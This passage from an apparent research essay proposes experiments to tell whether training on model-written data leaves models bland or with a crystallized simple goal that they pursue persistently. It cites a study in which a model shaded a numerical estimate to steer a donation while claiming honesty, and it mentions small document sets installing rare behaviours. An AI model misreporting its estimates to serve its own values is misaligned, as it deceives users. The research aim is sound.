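These measures would also miss most tail loss. Suppose 98% of a model's answers to one survey question are at one end of a scale from 0 to 1, and the other 2% are at the opposite end. If the rare answers disappear, the question's average score moves by 0.02. If a value's score is the average of 50 questions and only this one changes, the value's score moves by 0.0004, too little to see on a map.

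Developers could help narrow the possible causes by publishing, for each release, the share of model-written text at every stage of training, which models wrote it and how they filtered it. Researchers could then separate some of the other causes by comparing existing models. The difference between base and tuned versions of one release isolates the effect of later training, and comparing sizes within one family, such as the seven versions of Qwen1.5 that Mazeika and colleagues tested, comes close to isolating the effect of scale.

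To isolate the effect of model-written data, a developer would need two models that differ only in how much of it was in their training data. Kang's team trained many models that nearly meet this condition, and similar sets of models could be compared on their values as well as their average loss.

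## Tests that could tell averaging from the formation of a simple goal

Comparing two models that differ only in their share of model-written training data could show whether such data changes values, but not whether the changed model had become bland or acquired a simple goal. The experiment described here is a proposed way to tell these outcomes apart, and its numbers are suggestions.

### The proposed experiment

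Researchers choose 200 dilemmas, 40 each about lying, medicine, public budgets, road safety and privacy. They collect 100 written answers to each dilemma from different people and fine-tune an open model on all 20,000 to produce generation 0. This model answers every dilemma 200 times, and the researchers train the next model on half of those answers. They continue for ten generations, starting each round of training from the same base model.

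The chains of models differ in three settings:

- The sampling temperature is either 1 or 0.8.
- The researchers keep half of the answers at random, or they keep the half that a separate model rates most helpful.
- Rare views are either left to chance or protected. To protect them, the researchers add a few human answers that express them to every generation's training data.

This gives eight combinations. With eight chains for each, the experiment takes 640 rounds of fine-tuning, which is practical for a model of about 7 billion parameters. Chains with a temperature of 1, random selection and no protection come closest to pure random copying. They would lose about two thirds of the 2% views within ten generations, according to the extinction formula of Benati and colleagues. The experiment needs both protected and unprotected chains to link a change in values to tail loss. If both kinds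 acquire the same goal, something other than tail loss produced it.

A helpfulness filter may favour one side of a dilemma even if nobody intends it to. The researchers should use the filter to score generation 0's answers before they start, to find out which side, if any, it favours. Filters can also reduce variety without favouring any values. When Riis filtered out words that led a simple language model into contexts it had never seen, the model could write for longer, but its text became more repetitive.

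The experiment also needs a control for low entropy. For each final model, the researchers take generation 0 and lower its sampling temperature until its verdicts have the same average entropy as the final model's. This reduces variety without retraining. If a final model sacrifices more for honesty than its control does, low entropy can't be the reason.

Researchers have to match models by their measured entropy, because models can differ in decisiveness at the same temperature setting. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent models on 20 moral dilemmas at a temperature of 1. Some switched abruptly from one verdict to the other as their graded opinion crossed the middle, while others changed gradually over a wide range. The width of this transition varied about thirtyfold, from 0.03 to 0.95.

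The control doesn't work for dilemmas on which generation 0 gives two answers equally often, because a lower temperature leaves them equal. The random-copying chains are the better comparison for those dilemmas.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The table compares four explanations. "Less randomness" means that a model has the same preferences as generation 0 but expresses them more consistently, as the control does.

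| Measurement | Chance alone | Less randomness | Regression to the centre | Crystallization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final position | Scattered, in proportion to the original shares | The original mode | Near the original mean | Wherever the principle leads, including the extremes |
| Agreement between chains after a 50/50 start | Chains split | Chains split | Chains share a middle answer | Chains may share a principle or adopt different ones |
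| Predicting choices in a new subject from a few considerations | Little or no gain | Same as the control | No better than guessing the usual answer | Better than the control and the usual answer |
| Rare situations | The base model's habits | Generation 0's likeliest verdict | A common verdict or "it depends" | The principle, applied confidently |
| Price accepted in trade-offs | Varies by chain, with no trend | Unchanged | Typical | Much higher for one value |
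| Persistence when obstructed | No trend | Unchanged | Unchanged or lower | Higher on tasks that serve that value |
| More search effort | Little change | Same as generation 0 | Plans stay balanced | One value gains and others lose |
| Return of rare data | Lost views return | A higher temperature restores them without new data | Lost views return and extend to similar cases | The model learns the cases it is shown but doesn't extend them |

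The researchers should say in advance what counts as the centre, or they could later call almost any result central. They also need dilemmas, like the American survey question on abortion, on which the mean, the mode and the extremes are far apart.

The predictions about returning data are the least certain. A model with a firm principle might learn an exception easily if developers show it enough examples, and a bland model might be slow to learn anything unusual.

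### When eight chains agree

Suppose generation 0 answers "yes" and "no" equally often to a dilemma. Under pure chance, each chain is equally likely to end with a majority for either answer. The probability that all eight chains end on "yes" is (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256, and "no" has the same probability. The chance that all eight agree is therefore

2 × (1/2)⁸ = 1/128 ≈ 0.8%.

This calculation holds even if the chains haven't reached fixation, because neither side has an advantage at any stage. A split at least as uneven as seven to one has a probability of 18/256, or 7%, so chance becomes a reasonable explanation again if just one chain goes the other way.

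The test works only if generation 0 is split almost evenly between the two answers. If it says "yes" 90% of the time and the chains run until one answer remains, all eight agree 43% of the time by chance. Even a 51/49 split can mislead if each generation learns from a large sample. With 10,000 answers to a dilemma, drift typically moves the share by only 1.6 percentage points in ten generations, so the majority answer often stays ahead and all eight chains agree about 9% of the time. With 100 answers, drift moves the share by about 15 points, and all eight agree only 0.8% of the time. This is one reason to keep only 100 answers to each dilemma.

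Unanimous results are also more likely to occur by chance when there are many dilemmas. If 50 dilemmas start evenly divided and their outcomes are independent, the probability of at least one unanimous result is 32%, and the probability of three or more is less than 1%. The outcomes may not be independent, since a model that becomes stricter about one lie may become stricter about others. The baseline should therefore be the number of unanimous results that the random-copying chains produce. More answers from the same chains can't replace more chains or more dilemmas. Huang makes the same point about a study of 1.35 million trials, in which each comparison rests on at most 18 dilemmas.

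Eight chains are too few to detect a modest bias. If each chain has an 80% chance of ending on "yes", all eight agree only 17% of the time. With 20 chains, the researchers could look for at least 15 ending on the same answer, which happens 4% of the time by chance and 80% of the time with this bias.

Agreement among all eight chains is evidence of a directional bias, but the bias need not come from a goal. The helpfulness filter might reward "yes", "yes" might be easier for the base model to learn, or all the chains might inherit a habit of using the word. They could also agree on "it depends", which would be a bland result. Disagreement doesn't rule out crystallization, because each chain could acquire a different goal. Repeating the experiment with another base model would show whether the direction depends on the model that all the chains share.

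### Predicting choices in a new subject

To test for a short rule, the researchers fit a model with only a few parameters to each generation's choices between two options, A and B:

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = b + w₁L + w₂F + w₃D.

L is how many more lives A saves than B, F is how many more false statements it involves, and D is how many more instructions it disobeys. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ measure how much each consideration matters, and b measures any tendency to choose an option because it is labelled A. The researchers fit the formula to choices about four subjects, such as lying, medicine, budgets and road safety, and use it to predict choices about privacy. They then repeat this, leaving out each of the other subjects in turn.

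The score should measure how much better the full formula predicts a model's answers than a formula that contains only b. A model that always answers "A" scores zero, because b alone predicts its answers perfectly. A model that has memorised a list of unrelated verdicts also scores near zero, because the weights that fit one subject don't help predict its answers on another. The score should rise if the same few considerations increasingly determine the model's answers on every subject.

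Part of a rise in the score could come from less noise, which the entropy-matched control would reveal. A high score may also reflect a crude shortcut. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), price alone predicted all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices when it played a student. This may reflect thrift, or price may just be an easy way to answer a question full of numbers. Researchers could restate the same trade-offs in hours, distance or effort and check whether the model still follows the same rule.

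### What a model will give up

The trade-off test measures how much of one good a model will sacrifice for another. For example, an agent finds a false statement in a report it is preparing, and correcting the statement would delay the report. Researchers vary the delay from one minute to one month and find the point at which the agent corrects the statement half the time. If that point is one hour for generation 0 and five days for the final model, lower randomness can't explain the change, since changing the temperature doesn't move this point.

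The agent may have become more honest, or it may have stopped caring about delays. The researchers should also measure how much money it will give up, how much user dissatisfaction it will accept and how many instructions it will disobey to stay honest. A rise in all three would suggest that it has become more honest.

A model that always gives the same answer can seem willing to accept any price. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave six models a published survey on water quality and asked them to advise a household how to vote on improvements that would raise its taxes. In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted "yes" all 600 times, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years and the household earned $75,000. But when asked for the highest acceptable tax for a household with a larger income, the model gave median answers between $575 and $1,650 a year,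 so its unanimous votes are weak evidence that it valued clean water above almost everything.

One of Alexander and Kling's tests is that support should fall as the tax rises. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed, with support of 0% and 8% at a tax of $3,000. Another test is that a larger benefit should be worth at least as much as a smaller one that it includes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed this second test in five of eight comparisons, because they put a lower price on improving a whole region than on improving the local area within it.

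The proposed experiment can apply both checks. If an agent corrects the report at every delay tested, the researchers should record that they found no delay at which it stops, not that it would accept any delay. If it accepts a longer delay to correct one false statement than to correct that statement and another, its answers don't give a usable measure of how much delay it will accept. The instructions must also stay the same in every generation, because changing them can change the answers. When Alexander and Kling let models reason before naming a maximum tax, Haiku's answers rose by a factor of 2.8 and GPT-4o's by a factor of 2.3.

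### Habits that look like opinions

A model's bias towards a particular word or answer position can look like a moral opinion. Huang asked models whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it, then changed the order and labels of the options. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Bias towards the word "no" accounted for 0.70 of this, and bias towards the last option accounted for 0.21.

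Reversing the question doesn't always expose such a habit. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed a bias of only 0.08 in that test. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order, the model still had a pull of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed.

These habits affect a model's answers most when it is nearly undecided, which is where the agreement test begins. Eight chains that all tend to answer "no" could end on the same side of a 50/50 dilemma without sharing any moral view. The habits can also seem to fade as a model becomes more certain, because they have little effect on a firm opinion. To check whether a late generation has really lost a habit, the researchers need new dilemmas on which that generation is still divided.

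To avoid this problem, the model can state its decision in its own words and a separate model can record it. When Huang did this, two families of judge models agreed on 99.3% of the answers and never recorded opposite decisions. The results also matched separate ratings on a graded scale fairly well, with a median correlation of 0.87. In the proposed experiment, the training answers should be free text too, so that a habit of choosing "A" can't pass from one model generation to the next.

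Another difficulty is that results can depend on whether models are allowed to answer neutrally. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values that models endorse in the abstract with their choices in concrete situations. When models could decline to rank two values in the abstract, the rankings they did give matched their forced choices in concrete situations much better. When they could stay neutral in the concrete situations, many kept answering "depends" or "equal preference", and the match fell to around zero or below.

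Researchers should ask each question both with and without a neutral option. The share of neutral answers directly measures blandness, and the forced choices show which way a model leans. If every question forced a choice, a chain of models that moved from firm answers to "it depends" would look unchanged.

### Questionnaires and ordinary requests

Questionnaires can make a model's values look more coherent than its behaviour. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open models' answers to standard questionnaires about values and personality with how likely each model was to produce various replies to realistic requests for advice. Ratings from 681 people were used to identify the values and traits those replies expressed. Two value questionnaires ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74,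 but the correlation between a questionnaire and the model's likely replies was only about 0.3.

Models scored questionnaire items about the same value alike, but this pattern disappeared in their replies. One reason is that questionnaire items often reveal what they are testing. For instance, Song and colleagues replaced the personality item "is talkative" with "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". When they rewrote the whole personality questionnaire this way, the share of variation that the intended traits explained fell from 49% to 24%. Rewriting the value questionnaire gave weaker evidence, with a fall from 53% to 43%.

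The same study shows how this could produce a false trend across generations. Training models to follow instructions raised the share from 42% to 61% for the original value questionnaire, but it stayed at about 45% for the rewritten items. A formula could therefore fit later models' questionnaire answers better because those models recognise the test more easily, even if their values haven't become simpler.

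The remedy is to embed the dilemmas in ordinary requests. A test of honesty could be a request for help with an email to a customer whose parcel the company has lost, without the word "honesty". Song and colleagues measured the probability of ready-made replies, so the proposed experiment should also examine what models write freely.

Some of the held-out choices should involve other agents, because a value that appears only when a model is answering a test would be weak evidence of a goal. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in simple decision tasks than in strategic games.

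### Effort and obstruction

Fitted utilities can predict a model's choices very accurately without predicting what the model will work for. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) used seven models' own choices to rank outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

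Judges who didn't know about the sponsor preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to change the quality of their work, since what they produced when the prompt told them to try hard beat their ordinary work 77% of the time. Work for an openly harmful cause beat work with no sponsor in only about 40% of comparisons.

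Values do affect behaviour in some other settings. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user would donate to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate was above a threshold. In one run, an estimate below 40 million meant a donation to the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and revised its figure until it reached 36 million, while repeatedly claiming to give its honest estimate. In a smaller exploratory test, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

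The two results are compatible, because a model may slightly change an uncertain estimate without writing a better essay. They also suggest how to test persistence. Like Betley and colleagues, the researchers should use pairs of tasks that differ only in their purpose. For example, an agent could have to correct a false safety claim on a website in one version and the site's page numbers in the other. Both versions would include the same obstacles, such as a login that fails three times, a colleague who objects and an offer to hand the job to someone else. Extra persistence with the safety claim would be evidence that the agent cares about accuracy or safety, whereas equal persistence with both would suggest a general habit of finishing tasks.

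The test also needs a version where the agent notices the false claim during another task and nobody has asked for a correction. A crystallized value should affect the agent's behaviour there too. The researchers should also include a version with the instruction to try hard, to check that the test can detect effort at all.

A test of persistence should count different sensible attempts rather than repetitions, since weak models can get stuck in a loop. It should also interrupt the agent from time to time. In one block-building task, Everitt and colleagues replaced 20% of actions with random ones and added a passage from Wikipedia to 20% of the updates. An agent pursuing a goal should return to it after such a disturbance, while an agent stuck in a loop may stop repeating itself.

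### More search

If a model has one dominant value, giving it more plans to choose from should lead it to choose plans that serve that value better and other values worse. Suppose we score every plan for accuracy and for how little it disrupts colleagues, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on each scale. The two scores have a correlation of −0.8, so accurate plans tend to be disruptive. The table shows the average scores of the chosen plan.

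| Plans considered | Cares only about accuracy: accuracy | Cares only about accuracy: lack of disruption | Weighs both equally: each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | −1.2 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | −2.0 | 0.8 |

With only one plan to choose from, the two agents make the same choice. Their choices differ more as the number of plans grows, so this test can reveal a dominant value that doesn't show in ordinary behaviour. A model that only imitates typical choices should pick a similar plan however many it is offered.

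A long list of plans can distort the result. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models' answers moved towards the start of the list as it grew, even though the correct answers were evenly spread. A model faced with 100 plans might therefore read only the first few carefully and appear indifferent to the rest. The researchers could instead present the plans two at a time in random order and let the winner of each comparison advance.

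### Lost ability and returning data

A model that has become less capable may seem to have lost its goals. It might fail to correct a report because it no longer understands the claim or can't use the website. Everitt and colleagues' score corrects for this only if researchers have measured the model's abilities. In the proposed experiment, researchers should therefore test each generation's reading, planning and tool use separately, and judge its persistence only on tasks whose individual steps it can perform.

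The test environment should also change in ways that don't affect the difficulty. Arghal and colleagues found that their model's behaviour survived such changes. If a late generation's persistence disappears when a button moves to another part of the page, the model probably learned a routine.

For the recovery test, the researchers fine-tune each final model on 10, 50 or 250 of the human answers that express a lost exception. They then test the model on similar cases it hasn't seen. The figure of 250 comes from research that Gilestro cites, in which about that many documents were enough to install a rare behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

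The returned answers must come from the original collection. In Gilestro's simulations, once a population's own collapsed output had become its standard, the population never recovered what it had lost, no matter what real data it later received. A filter trained on late generations could cause a similar failure by rejecting the rare answers as mistakes.

Any strongly trained answer is slow to change, so slow relearning alone wouldn't show that a model's principle was the cause. Some of the random-copying chains will have lost the same exception by accident, and these can serve as a comparison. If a suspected crystallized model needs many more examples than they do to relearn the exception, or learns the examples without applying the exception to similar cases, its principle is a plausible cause.

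### Which results would count

Crystallization would require that a few considerations predict the model's choices in a new subject better than they predict the choices of generation 0 and the entropy-matched control. The model would also have to become willing to give up more of several other goods for one value, and persist more on tasks that serve this value than on equally difficult tasks that don't. The final position could be common or rare, and different chains could end in different positions. If the change appeared mainly in chains without protection for rare views, tail loss would be a likely cause. If the helpfulness filter produced the change with or without that protection, selection would be the better explanation.

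Averaging, unlike the formation of a simple goal, would move most chains of model generations towards the mean on polarized dilemmas. Intermediate answers would become more common, even where few people had given them. The models would still accept typical trade-offs, and they wouldn't pursue goals more persistently. An increase in neutral answers would be weaker evidence of averaging, because the models may be evading the question instead of taking a moderate view.

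Several outcomes would support neither hypothesis. If the other chains scatter as the random-copying chains do, chance is enough to explain the result. If every chain settles on the majority answer and behaves like its entropy-matched control, the models' opinions have become rigid without becoming simpler or stronger. A model might also condemn every lie, including one that saves a life, yet still lie to avoid a five-minute delay. Its values would follow a short rule, but it wouldn't be pursuing a goal. If a model became more persistent in just one subject, that would be a narrow commitment.

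Even if these tests found no simple goal, tail loss might still leave a model with a simple principle that it pursues persistently only after agentic training. To test this, researchers could give all the final models the same reinforcement learning on long tasks unrelated to the dilemmas, then measure again how much each model gives up for a principle and how long it persists. If only the models from unprotected chains began to give up a great deal for a principle, tail loss combined with agentic training would be dangerous, even though tail loss had seemed harmless by itself.
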